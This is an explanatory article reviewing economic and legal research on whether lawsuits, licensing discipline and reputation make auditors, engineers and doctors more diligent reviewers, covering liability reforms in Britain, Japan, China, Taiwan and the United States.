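# Do lawsuits and licences make professional reviewers more careful? The evidence from auditors, engineers and doctors

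## How could the threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence make a reviewer more careful?

A professional reviewer is a person or firm paid to check a piece of work, or somebody's condition, and approve it, reject it or report on it. Auditors, engineers who approve designs, and doctors all do this. When they miss something, the people who relied on them can sue, a licensing board can end their right to practise, and clients can go elsewhere. Economists and lawyers have long argued that the prospect of such losses makes reviewers more careful, an effect they call deterrence. Researchers have tested the argument mostly on American auditors and doctors, and their results conflict.

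A miss is a real fault that the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is sound work that the reviewer rejects or flags. Diligence is the effort and care that help a reviewer find a larger share of real faults without a matching rise in false alarms. A reviewer can always miss fewer faults by rejecting more of everything, but that is caution rather than diligence, because false alarms rise too.

### What each profession checks

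An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatements, meaning errors big enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, cite a common rule of thumb that a 5% risk of a material misstatement remaining after the audit is acceptable. Auditors also have to judge whether the client can stay in business for another year. If they have substantial doubt, they publish a warning called a going-concern opinion.

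An engineer who approves a design checks drawings and calculations against the loads the structure must carry and the codes it must meet. In the United States, a licensed engineer then stamps the design with a seal. By law, an engineer who stamps a design must actually have directed or checked the work, a duty called responsible charge.

Radiologists are the doctors closest to pure reviewers, since their job is to look at a scan and report what they see. But most research on medical liability concerns other specialties. Bertoli and Grembi (2017), in *Medical Malpractice*, found that studies of how liability affects treatment choices concentrate on obstetrics and cardiology, where doctors choose treatments as well as diagnose. A finding about caesarean sections is therefore only indirect evidence of how carefully doctors check.

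### Four sources of pressure

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguishes two rules for deciding whether someone who is sued must pay. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it. Under the much more common negligence rule, that person pays only if they took less than "due care", a standard the courts set. An auditor who followed the profession's standards and still missed a fraud would have a defence under the negligence rule.

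A licensing test changes who does the reviewing by keeping some people out. A licensing board can also reprimand, suspend or expel people already in practice, and only this discipline threatens a working reviewer. Studdert and Mello (2019), in *In From the Cold?*, treat medical boards and the courts as institutions with the same aim of holding individuals to account. They contrast both with the patient-safety movement, which grew rapidly after the US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human*. That report argued that fear of malpractice suits discourages doctors from disclosing errors, so a threat meant to prevent mistakes could also stop hospitals from learning about them. Studdert and Mello accept that this tension exists but think the movement was wrong to dismiss the law.

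Reputation can discipline a reviewer without a court or a licensing board. Linda DeAngelo's classic argument about auditors starts from the fact that the company under audit pays the auditor, who might overlook an error to keep the client. But if the lapse came to light, other clients might leave too, so the profits the firm expects from them act as what she called a "collateral bond". A large firm has more of these profits at stake, so it should be harder to corrupt. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had shown the learning curve in audit costs on which she based those expected profits. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering an error very vague. This second objection is a good one, because a reason to report errors does not necessarily give an auditor a reason to look harder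 for them.

Reputation and the threat of lawsuits often give reviewers the same incentives, but one can be present without the other. Rothenberg points out that auditors in some countries outside the United States face virtually no legal liability.

The last source of pressure is being publicly named. A firm's partners share the damage to its reputation, whereas a published name ties the failure to one person, such as the engagement partner who led the audit. Names can become known even without a formal rule on naming. Reynolds and Francis (2000) suggest in *Does Size Matter?* that the local business community may learn the names of the key staff involved in a bad audit.

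All four can act through general deterrence, the effect of a threat on everyone exposed to it, or specific deterrence, the effect of an accusation on the person accused. In medicine the two groups overlap heavily. According to the review *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, up to 75% of doctors in low-risk specialties and 99% in high-risk ones will face at least one claim by the age of 65.

### The basic deterrence model

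Shavell's version of the model has three quantities: spending on care, *x*; the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises; and the harm an accident does, *h*. Society does best when the total *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible, which happens when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Some accidents will still occur, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause. If the injurer has to pay *h* every time, the injurer's own expected costs are also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so self-interest leads to the right amount of care.

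For a professional reviewer, *p*(*x*) is the chance of a miss when the reviewer spends *x* on effort. Let *q* be the chance that a miss leads to a successful claim, and *s* the share of the loss *h* that falls on the reviewer after insurers and employers have paid theirs. The reviewer's own expected costs are then *x* + *p*(*x*)*qsh*. The reviewer adds effort until the next dollar of it reduces expected personal loss by only a dollar. Because *q* and *s* are usually well below one, the reviewer reaches that point early.

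Suppose ten extra hours of checking cost a reviewer $2,000 and cut the chance of missing a $1 million fault from 5% to 3%. Society gains 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $20,000, on average, which is ten times the cost. But if only one miss in ten leads to a paid claim, and the reviewer bears a tenth of that claim, the reviewer gains just 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $200. Because this is less than the $2,000 cost, a reviewer who thinks only about money would stop before doing the extra checks.

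The gain would have to rise tenfold, to $2,000, for the reviewer to break even. That would happen if every miss led to a paid claim, or if claims stayed rare but the reviewer bore the whole loss. Reputation could also close the gap, but only if each paid claim cost the reviewer a further $900,000 in lost business.

Under the negligence rule, a reviewer who meets the standard of due care escapes liability altogether, so complying saves the whole expected loss, not just part of it. If the standard requires exactly those ten hours, doing them saves the reviewer 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $500. That is more than $200 but still far less than $2,000.

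Shavell also describes a textbook remedy for injurers who often escape liability, which is to multiply damages by 1/*q*. Here that means awarding $10 million for a $1 million fault. The reviewer would still pay only a tenth of the award and would again only break even, and that tenth would be $1 million, more than many individuals own. When injurers cannot pay what they owe, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem, bigger awards add nothing to the incentive.

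A tougher standard doesn't necessarily make every reviewer more careful. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* presents a model in which raising the required quality leads some low-skill auditors to do worse audits. One possible reason is that, under the negligence rule, an auditor who finds the standard too expensive to meet may stop trying and accept the risk of paying damages.

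### Where the chain can break

A reviewer who misses an error faces no legal consequences unless somebody discovers it. Doxey and colleagues discuss an auditor who does no work and signs a clean opinion. Because material misstatements are fairly rare, the opinion is usually right and nobody has anything to sue over. They also report that from August 2004 to July 2021, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the auditors of US-listed companies, found 4,412 audits deficient. Those inspections uncovered only 233 restatements (formal corrections of published accounts), or roughly one for every nineteen deficient audits. Doxey and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the accounts were sound, which seems a fair reading. But it also means that a poor audit seldom leaves investors with a visible error to complain about. In medicine, by contrast,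 many patients with real injuries never sue.

Even when a fault comes to light, somebody has to attribute it to the reviewer. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17%. They add that auditors are unlikely to have been complicit in every case, so nobody knows what the right percentage would be. People can also be blamed for errors they did not make. Issues in Science and Technology's *From Medical Malpractice to Quality Assurance* cites an estimate that 19% of malpractice claims with little or no evidence of error still end in payment. Such payments weaken deterrence just as missed claims do, because the incentive to take care is the difference between what a careless reviewer expects to pay and what a careful one does.

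Delay shrinks the incentive further. An undersized beam may stand for decades until an unusual load exposes it, and the engineer may have retired by then. If the $200 in the example arrived five years late, a reviewer who discounts the future at 10% a year would value it at about $124. But slow proceedings are themselves a punishment. Bertoli and Grembi report an estimate that doctors spend, on average, more than four years of a 40-year career with a malpractice claim open against them.

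Insurance can weaken the threat of a lawsuit. In *On Liability and Insurance*, the founding paper on the subject, Shavell (1982) argues that the effect depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can observe how careful each customer is and set premiums to match, careless customers pay more and the incentive to take care remains. If it cannot, full cover would remove that incentive, so insurers typically sell partial cover, which preserves some of it. Malpractice insurance for American doctors seems to leave less incentive than either case. Bertoli and Grembi note that awards rarely exceed the policy limit, that individual doctors' premiums do not depend on their claims record, and that doctors can pass part of the premium on to patients through higher fees. No policy covers the lost time, the distress or the damage to a doctor's name, and these may account for most of whatever deterrent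 effect lawsuits have. Auditors can also protect themselves by incorporating. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicts that the wealthiest auditors will incorporate when the law lets them, and then move their wealth out of the corporation.

The model also assumes that reviewers have a reasonable idea of the risk they face, but doctors may not. The review *Defensive Medicine* reports that 68% of doctors in the five US states with the highest malpractice risk say they practise defensively, meaning in ways intended to avoid lawsuits, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest risk. If fear varies so little with the actual law, changing the law may not alter behaviour much.

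### How researchers measure diligence

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the usual starting definition of audit quality, which is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both find a breach in the client's accounts and report it. An auditor who finds 80% of serious errors and reports 90% of those would report 72% of all serious errors. Effort mostly affects whether the auditor finds a breach, while independence mostly affects whether the auditor reports it, and a legal threat might work on either. *A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) defines audit quality more broadly, as greater assurance that the financial reporting is of high quality. It also criticises how little guidance researchers have on choosing among the many proxies for audit quality.

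Hours worked are the most direct sign of effort, but outsiders rarely see them, and extra hours can go into paperwork that protects the firm. Audit fees are easier to find. They rise with hours, but they also rise when an auditor charges more for a risky client. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) adds that part of the fee pays for the right to claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. So if fees rise with liability, the client may be buying more checking or just better insurance.

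Other measures start from the accounts. A restatement suggests that the auditor missed something, but restatements reveal only the errors that someone later found and the company admitted. Researchers also look for unusual accruals, which are adjustments that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. Large unexplained accruals may mean that the auditor let management distort the company's profits. But management decides on the accruals before the auditor reviews them, so this measure reflects the client's honesty as well as the auditor's diligence.

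Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, tested which of 14 measures of audit quality predicted the six most common allegations in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 investor lawsuits against auditors. With all the measures in the same regression, restatements predicted all six allegations and total accruals predicted only one. Estimates of *unusual* accruals, which are often used in this literature, predicted none. The benchmark is shaky, because nearly all these cases were settled without anyone proving the allegations at trial. Still, a study that relies on restatements deserves more trust than one that relies on accruals alone.

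Going-concern opinions are harder to interpret. Reynolds and Francis found that only 3.8% of 6,747 American companies received one in 1996, and 9.2% of those showing signs of financial distress. Clients who receive one are more likely to change auditors, but an auditor who wrongly withholds one risks a lawsuit. Reynolds and Francis therefore treat more warnings as a sign that the auditor is standing up to the client, whereas Rajgopal and colleagues expected warnings to go with deficient audits. The number of warnings cannot show which view is right unless we also know which companies later failed.

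Studies of doctors mostly count bad outcomes. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) lists deaths, readmissions, birth injuries and official patient safety indicators among the measures used. These counts need careful adjustment for how ill the patients were, because very sick patients can die even under excellent doctors. Studdert and Mello describe hospitals' error reporting as selective and often missing crucial information about causes. A hospital that starts reporting its errors more honestly can also appear to have become less safe.

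### Separating the law's effect from everything else

An audit firm that takes on risky clients will have more lawsuits and more restatements, however carefully it checks, so comparing reviewers who face many lawsuits with those who face few can't show whether the legal threat makes them more careful. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are events outside the reviewers' control that change the legal threat for some and not for others. A common example is a damage cap, a legal limit on what a court may award, usually for pain and suffering.

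Difference-in-differences is the standard way to analyse such an event. Suppose that injuries in states with a new cap rise from 10 to 13 per thousand patients, while in states without one they rise from 10 to 11 over the same years. The estimated effect of the cap is the difference between the two increases, or 2 injuries per thousand. This is right only if injury rates would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the cap, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together before the cap, but a state that passes one in the middle of an insurance crisis may be changing in other ways too.

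Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black used this design to study hospital injuries. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that had none in that period. A cap weakens the threat, so if deterrence works, injuries should rise after a state adopts one.

It can be hard to tell whether a reform raises or lowers the pressure on doctors. Under joint and several liability, any one of several wrongdoers may have to pay the whole loss. Bertoli and Grembi count abolishing this rule as an increase in pressure on doctors, even though it sounds like relief for defendants, because doctors can no longer rely on the hospital's resources to meet a claim. They also found that well-designed studies of American reforms meant to reduce liability disagreed. Some found more caesarean sections afterwards, some found fewer, and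 some found no change.

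## Do auditors check more carefully when the law exposes them to larger claims?

Legislators and judges have several times abruptly changed how much an auditor can lose after a bad audit. Most studies of these changes find that auditors react. When their exposure rises, they tend to issue more warnings and charge more, and in China they also record more hours. When their exposure falls, they accept riskier clients and issue fewer warnings. Britain is the best-known exception. From 2001, partners could shield their personal wealth from claims, and their audits did not measurably change. But the reform protected only partners who had not made the mistake, so it is a poor test of whether the threat of a claim makes the partner doing the audit more careful.

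### Britain and Japan: shielding partners who were not at fault

Until 2001, nearly all British audit firms were partnerships with unlimited liability. If a claim exceeded what the firm could pay, every partner's house and savings were at risk, even if that partner had never met the client. The six largest firms had 3 open claims in 1983 and 627 in 1993, and insurers became reluctant to cover them. A 2001 reform let firms become limited liability partnerships (LLPs). In an LLP, a negligent partner can still lose personal assets, but the other partners can lose only the money they have in the firm.

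*The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability* (Lennox and Li, 2012) gives the example of a firm with $50 million that faces a $150 million lawsuit. In an unlimited partnership, the partners lose the $50 million and up to $100 million of their own money. In a limited liability partnership, they lose the $50 million, and only the negligent partner pays anything more.

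In theory, becoming an LLP could raise or lower audit quality. Partners in an LLP have less reason to watch over each other's audits or to spend the firm's money on training. But each has more reason to take care over their own audits, because care now protects their savings, which a colleague's mistake could previously have wiped out anyway.

To find out which effect is larger, Lennox and Li compared 38 firms that became LLPs between 2001 and 2008 with 57 that kept unlimited liability. Their data cover 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008. They found no significant change in how often auditors gave a modified opinion, which is any opinion other than a clean one. (About half of the modified opinions they sampled were going-concern warnings.) Unusual accruals, fees and the number of clients did not change either.

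The finding of no effect is more convincing for fees than for audit quality. The estimated change in fees is a rise of 1.2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1.5% to a rise of about 4%, so it is unlikely that noise in the data is hiding a large effect. For quality, the difficulty is that private companies account for 97% of the audits, and auditing them carries less risk of a lawsuit because fewer people rely on their accounts. A change that affected only listed clients could be too diluted to detect in the average.

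The firms' choice of clients did change. Before the switch, listed companies made up 1.6% of clients and 5.8% of fees. Those shares then rose by about 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points, which were large increases relative to where they started. Lennox and Li also tested Dye's prediction that auditors with limited liability would move their wealth out of the firm. Among the 21 firms with usable figures, the average partner's stake rose at 13 and fell at 8, so there was no sign of a general withdrawal.

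Japan offered its audit firms the same choice in April 2008. Chi and Pan (2021), in *Legal liability, audit manpower allocation and audit quality*, studied 22,357 annual audits of listed companies between 2005 and 2017. Unlike Lennox and Li, they knew how many people worked on each audit. After an audit firm became an LLP, the average audit team, which had six licensed accountants, grew by about 10%, or less than one accountant. Fees rose by 9%. Firms also became less likely to have three or more partners sign the same audit, which makes sense if partners who signed now risked their own savings without colleagues to share the loss. But modified opinions and unusual accruals did not change, as in Britain.

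These results are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. By 2017 only seven audit firms in the sample were LLPs, although they audited about 80% of the companies. Chi and Pan's margins of error account for repeated observations of the same client, but not for how few firms chose to become LLPs. Any other change at the biggest Japanese audit firms after 2008 could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

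### China: exposing partners who were at fault

In China, becoming an LLP reduced audit partners' protection from claims, the opposite of its effect in Britain. Chinese firms that audited listed companies had mostly been limited liability companies, which protected even a negligent partner's personal assets. Between 2010 and 2013 the government made them convert to LLPs, which put negligent partners' personal assets at risk.

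After converting, Chinese auditors issued more modified opinions, including more going-concern warnings, and charged higher fees. Their clients also made less use of accruals to inflate profits. The changes were larger at local audit firms and for clients controlled by local governments. Clients' share prices rose in response to the reform, which suggests investors expected to gain from it.

Recorded hours are stronger evidence of careful checking than warnings or fees. Chinese audit firms must report the staff time they spend on each listed client to their professional institute. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022) used these records in *Does litigation risk increase audit effort?* and found that firms put more work into their audits after converting to a legal form with greater liability. The increase was larger for clients in financial distress and for those with large unusual accruals.

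Extra checking would be most useful for those clients, but they are also the most likely to lead to a lawsuit, so some of the extra time may have gone into paperwork for the firm's defence. The firms also report the figures themselves. The data stop in 2011, before many firms had converted, so they show an early reaction that may not have lasted. Even so, this is the closest any of these studies comes to observing effort.

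A later Chinese securities law that increased auditors' responsibilities had similar effects. *Litigation Risk and Key Audit Matter Disclosures* (2025) reports that audit hours and fees rose. In the "key audit matters" part of the audit report, which describes what was hardest to audit, auditors' descriptions became less like those for other companies in the same industry and covered more risks specific to the client. That is encouraging, since copying standard text takes little thought. The comparison is weaker than in the earlier reform because the law applied to every auditor at once, so the study has to compare clients that managed their earnings to different degrees.

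### Why the British and Chinese results differ

The two reforms changed the incentives of different people. In the deterrence model, a reviewer's effort depends on *s*, the share of the loss that falls on that reviewer. For the British partner who led an audit, *s* did not fall, and it may even have risen a little because colleagues' savings no longer helped to pay the claim. For the Chinese partner who led an audit, *s* rose because they could now lose everything they owned, rather than only their stake in the company. A clear effect in China and little or none in Britain is roughly what the model predicts.

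Older evidence from China fits this explanation. *Auditors' organizational form, legal liability, and reporting conservatism* (2011) covers 5,007 audits of Chinese listed companies between 2000 and 2004, when some audit firms were unlimited partnerships and others were limited companies. The partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions. Lennox and Li, who discuss this result, point out that a limited company, unlike an LLP, protects even the negligent partner. However, the study compares different firms, and cautious auditors may have preferred to work in partnerships.

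British firms also chose whether to switch, and a firm that expected its audits to get worse, and its clients to notice, had a reason not to. That could hide a harmful effect. But Lennox and Li asked the firms that kept unlimited liability why they had done so, and 8 of the 11 that replied said they wanted to keep their accounts private, which an LLP cannot do. Eleven replies is not many, but they make this bias look less serious. Chinese firms had no choice, so the results there include the reluctant ones. But a compulsory reform leaves no firm unconverted, so researchers can only compare firms that converted early with those that converted late.

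Lennox and Li suggest that the strength of other institutions also matters. They use an insurance underwriter's index of the litigation threat to audit firms, on which countries score between 1 and 15 and Britain scores 10. A British partner who had just gained some personal protection still worked for a firm that one very large award could destroy, and had a reputation to lose. China had fewer such pressures, so a new legal threat could make more difference there.

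A problem with that argument is that weak courts should also weaken the new threat. Chinese lawsuits against auditors were slow, and firms settled many of them privately. If negligent partners rarely had to pay, removing the limit on what they could lose should not have frightened them much. Perhaps they expected the courts to get tougher, or were responding to the government's clear interest in their work.

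The United States has the highest score on the index, 15, and an active regulator, so it is a useful place to test whether changes in liability matter only where other pressures are weak. If they do, American auditors should hardly have reacted to them.

### Federal law in the United States

American auditors appear to have reacted to a change in the law, since their audit opinions changed when it did. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for shareholders to sue over misleading accounts. A complaint had to contain specific facts that pointed strongly to a guilty state of mind, or judges could dismiss it early. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) notes that by 2000 the SEC was concerned that the weaker threat of lawsuits could affect auditors' behaviour.

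In *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006) studied 694 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. Auditors were significantly less likely to have given these companies a going-concern warning after the Act than before it, and the drop was particularly large among the six biggest audit firms. Because all the companies failed, every missing warning was an error in hindsight, which makes the result more informative than a count of warnings among companies in general. However, the same drop would appear if auditors had checked just as carefully but become less cautious in deciding whether to warn.

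Lennox and Li raise a more basic objection, that studies of the 1995 Act have no comparison group. The Act covered all auditors of listed companies, and the major American firms had become LLPs at almost the same time. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes or rule out other causes from the late 1990s.

The Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *StoneRidge* is a somewhat better test. It restricted class actions by investors against "secondary actors", such as accountants and banks, over a company's fraud. Investors could sue these firms only if the firms' own conduct met every element of a fraud claim, including that investors had relied on it. Brown, Heron and colleagues (2022) argue in *StoneRidge Investment Partners v. Scientific Atlanta* that the ruling reduced the risk of lawsuits without changing auditors' reputations. Lawsuit risk and reputation usually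 change together, because the scandal that brings a lawsuit also drives clients away.

After the ruling, the Big Four firms became more likely to accept clients with a high risk of litigation and less likely to drop them. Auditors charged these clients lower fees and gave them fewer going-concern opinions. In *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?*, a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Brown and colleagues interpret the drop in going-concern opinions as a decline in audit quality.

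The ruling's effects are hard to isolate because it came in January 2008, months before the worst of the financial crisis. The crisis could explain the lower fees, since struggling clients bargain harder. It doesn't easily explain the fall in going-concern warnings for risky companies, because a crisis should produce more of them. The fall in warnings is therefore better evidence that the ruling had an effect, but it doesn't show that auditors did less checking.

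Investors seem to have cared about the ruling because it reduced their chance of recovering money from a rich auditor. The share prices of Big Four clients fell by about 0.44% relative to what the market would predict, or $14 million for an average client, and they fell more for companies with little cash. The reduced chance of recovery would have made the shares less valuable even if the audits stayed as good as before.

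It is also unclear how much each legal change reduces what auditors actually pay. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, compared regions of the United States where appeals courts had interpreted the law differently, so a Supreme Court ruling changed more in some regions than in others. They found strong evidence that the 2011 *Janus* ruling, which narrowed the liability of those who help with a misstatement, reduced auditors' exposure. The 2007 *Tellabs* ruling, on how much evidence a complaint must contain, had little clear effect. *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions*, which covers 554 lawsuits from 1996 to 2007, found that some limits on liability slightly reduced how often investors sued auditors and how often auditors contributed to a settlement, but not how large the settlements were. So when auditors don't react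 to a legal change, it may be because the change barely affected their legal risk.

American law may now be moving the other way. In 2017 the insurance company AmTrust corrected five years of accounts, and investors sued its auditor, BDO. A federal appeals court in New York made it easier for them to argue that the standard wording of an audit opinion matters to investors. The law firm Cahill Gordon (2025) thinks the decision could significantly broaden auditors' liability for fraud. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear BDO's appeal (Carlton Fields, *Justices' BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability*). In a separate case about a collapsed hedge fund, a New York state judge upheld a finding that BDO had been negligent. BDO is contesting the ruling, which Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* describes as a possible new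 way for fund investors to sue an auditor they had no direct relationship with. The AmTrust decision binds federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so researchers could compare auditors there with auditors elsewhere.

### Differences among American states

Differences between state laws already allow comparisons of this kind. Suppose a bank lends to a company because its audited accounts look healthy, and the accounts turn out to be wrong. In some states the bank can sue the auditor for ordinary negligence, but in others it usually can't, because the auditor's contract was with the company. States also differ in how they divide damages when several defendants are at fault.

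Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, found that financially distressed companies were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion in states with high auditor liability. Those states may differ in many other ways, so they also examined two sudden legal changes, in which California (1992) and New Jersey (1995) sharply restricted the right of third parties to sue auditors. Modified opinions then became less common in both states, relative to other states. Companies in those other states serve as a comparison group, and the lack of one is the main weakness of the research on the 1995 federal Act. With only two states affected, however, a local economic shock in either could distort the result.

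In *The effect of auditor litigation risk on clients' access to bank debt*, Chy, De Franco and Su (2021) used a longer series of changes in state law. They could compare a state that had just changed its law with others that had not, because the changes came at different times. This makes it less likely that the results are a coincidence. When auditors' liability to third parties increased, their clients had fewer restatements, more going-concern opinions, and lower accruals that better predicted future cash flows.

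The fall in restatements is the most important of these findings, given how well restatements did in Rajgopal and colleagues' test of quality measures. But Honigsberg and colleagues note that restatements are the most consistent predictor of lawsuits against auditors, so greater liability gives auditors more reason to resist reopening old accounts as well as more reason to prevent errors. Restatements may therefore have fallen because auditors left old errors uncorrected. That wouldn't explain the better match between accruals and later cash flows, which an auditor can't produce by keeping quiet about old mistakes. Together, the two findings are probably the best evidence from any of these experiments that greater liability improves the accounts themselves.

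Chy and colleagues' main finding, that the clients of more exposed auditors got more and larger bank loans at lower cost, is weaker evidence that auditors checked more carefully, because banks are the third parties who gained a right to sue. They might have lent more because they trusted the accounts more, or because they could now claim against the auditor if the borrower failed. Lu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of auditor litigation risk on analyst coverage decisions*, found that more financial analysts followed the clients of auditors whose liability had increased. The effect was stronger where the auditor had a history of poor work. Those auditors may have improved the most, but the number of analysts following a client doesn't measure how carefully its accounts were audited.

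Other studies find that clients behave more cautiously when their auditors face greater liability. *Does Auditor Litigation Risk Constrain Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (2025) links higher liability to less tax avoidance, and finds more tax avoidance in New Jersey and California, where liability had fallen. In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini (2012) used 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004 to study the reserves that insurers set aside for future claims. They present their results as the first evidence that state liability standards affect auditors' behaviour. The idea is that auditors in stricter states demand more conservative reserves. Neither outcome is a clear sign of better checking, because tax avoidance is often legal and a reserve can be too large as well as too small.

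One study suggests that clients' exposure to legal claims also affects the quality of their accounts. Under the "audit interference rule", an auditor can blame a client's own negligence only if it interfered with the audit. Several states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which shifted legal risk from auditors towards their clients. In *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Fox School of Business), Hyun Jong Park and colleagues found that clients then paid higher audit fees and had fewer restatements. If only the auditor's exposure mattered, the accounts should have got worse. The researchers argue that clients with more at stake demand better audits, but managers may also have prepared the accounts more carefully before any auditor saw them.

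### Which outcomes show effort?

Much of this evidence is about prices and choices of client, and only a small part of it concerns effort. The outcomes differ a good deal in how much they can show:

| Outcome | What it shows about effort | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Audit hours | The most direct evidence, if firms report honestly | Rose in China after both reforms |
| Licensed staff on each audit | Fairly direct, though staff may work fewer hours each | Rose in Japan |
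| Restatements | Indirect: fewer errors, or fewer errors admitted | Fell when US states raised auditors' liability; also fell when some shifted risk to clients |
| Modified and going-concern opinions | Could be more care or more caution | Rose in China; fell after US exposure fell; no change in Britain or Japan |
| Audit fees | Could be more work or a higher price for risk | Rose in China and Japan; fell for risky US clients after *StoneRidge*; no change in Britain |
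| Riskiness of clients | None | Rose in Britain, and at the Big Four after *StoneRidge* |
| Bank loans, analyst coverage, share prices | None directly | Moved with auditors' liability in the US |

Fees are the hardest measure to interpret because they can rise without auditors doing more work. Honigsberg and colleagues cite an industry estimate that lawsuits cost American audit firms about 15% of their annual revenue. A 60% increase in the expected cost of claims would therefore add costs equal to 9% of revenue, which could raise fees by as much as they rose in Japan. In Japan, though, more work is the likelier explanation, given the extra licensed staff and the rarity of lawsuits against auditors. Rajgopal and colleagues offer some support for linking fees to effort. They found that clients who spent a larger share of their payments to the auditor on the audit were less often the subject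 of five of the six most common allegations. But that share also reflects how much the auditor depends on consulting income, so it is a measure of independence as well as hours.

A change in clients can also make an auditor look more or less careful. For example, the Big Four took on risky clients after *StoneRidge*, which could raise the number of restatements among their clients even if the auditors' effort didn't decline. Comparing the same client before and after a legal change largely removes this problem if the client keeps its auditor.

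The strongest case that liability makes auditors more diligent combines evidence from two countries. Zhang and colleagues found more audit hours in China, and Chy and colleagues found fewer restatements in the United States. A more convincing test would follow the same audits to see whether a change in the law led to extra hours, and whether the extra hours helped auditors catch more errors.

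## Does being sued make an audit firm more careful?

Audits seem to improve after investors sue the auditor. Researchers have found fewer errors afterwards at the firms and offices involved, at rival firms in the same industry, and among individual partners in Taiwan. But luck or pressure from regulators could explain some of the improvement. In the United States, lawsuits are also poorly targeted at careless auditors, and they have become rare.

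A lawsuit under an existing law should change how an audit firm works only if it changes the firm's beliefs about its risk of being sued or the quality of its own work. Unlike a new law, the lawsuit doesn't change how much a missed error will cost, so a firm that already knew its risk of a claim would have no reason to work differently afterwards. Peecher and Zhou (2025), in *Why Auditors Need to Think Like Litigators for Risk Management*, argue that auditors systematically underestimate the risk of litigation. If they do, a claim could well surprise them.

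### Sued firms and their rivals

Lennox and Li (2014), in *Accounting misstatements following lawsuits against auditors*, tested whether recent lawsuits against an audit firm predicted misstatements in the accounts it later audited. Misstatements became significantly less frequent after investors sued a firm, and more frequent at firms that nobody had sued. The link between lawsuits and fewer misstatements was stronger at the offices directly implicated than at the firm's other offices.

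All of a firm's offices share its finances, so if the improvement came only from the firm's fear of paying again, it should have been about the same at every office. A stronger effect at the accused office suggests that something happened there, such as retraining or closer supervision. An earlier study by Schmidt, which Chang (2026) summarises in *Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners' Audit Quality?*, also looked at accused offices. Their clients later made less use of unusual accruals to raise profits, and the auditors took longer to issue their reports, either because they checked more or perhaps because they were just more hesitant to sign.

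Cao, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Auditor Litigation*, studied auditors who had not been sued. After a lawsuit against one auditor, misstatements became significantly less frequent among other auditors' clients in the same industry. Audit fees and going-concern opinions also rose. The study found no such effect among auditors in the same region.

That difference may arise because auditors in one industry deal with similar accounts, so a lawsuit over how a software company recorded its sales gives auditors of other software companies something specific to check. A general fear of the courts, or local gossip about a rival being sued, would probably have spread by region too. However, the client's managers are often defendants as well, and managers of competing companies may have corrected their own accounts before any auditor saw them. The higher fees suggest that auditors also reacted, though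 they may only have charged more for the risk.

Cao and colleagues' result seems to contradict Lennox and Li's finding that misstatements became more frequent at firms nobody had sued. Both could be right if auditors become less careful in years with few lawsuits and more careful again when a lawsuit involves an industry they work in.

### Individual partners in Taiwan

In Taiwan, two partners sign each public company's audit, and both are personally liable for it. A public-interest body, the Securities and Futures Investors Protection Center, brings nearly all the class actions. Chang could therefore follow individual partners before and after the Center sued them.

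The study covers financially distressed companies from 1999 to 2023. Because it distinguishes those that went bankrupt within a year from those that did not, it can count misses and false alarms separately, unlike most studies of going-concern opinions.

| Partners | Share of failing clients warned | Share of surviving clients warned |
|---|---|---|
| Never sued | 41% of 104 | 2.4% of 15,498 |
| Sued, before the lawsuit | 41% of 100 | 3.5% of 7,655 |
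| Sued, after the lawsuit | 59% of 29 | 3.1% of 4,735 |

After a lawsuit, partners missed fewer failures without giving more false alarms. If they had only become more cautious, false alarms should have risen as well. (A warning to a company that survives isn't always a mistake, since the doubt may have been reasonable at the time, but a more cautious partner would still give more of them.)

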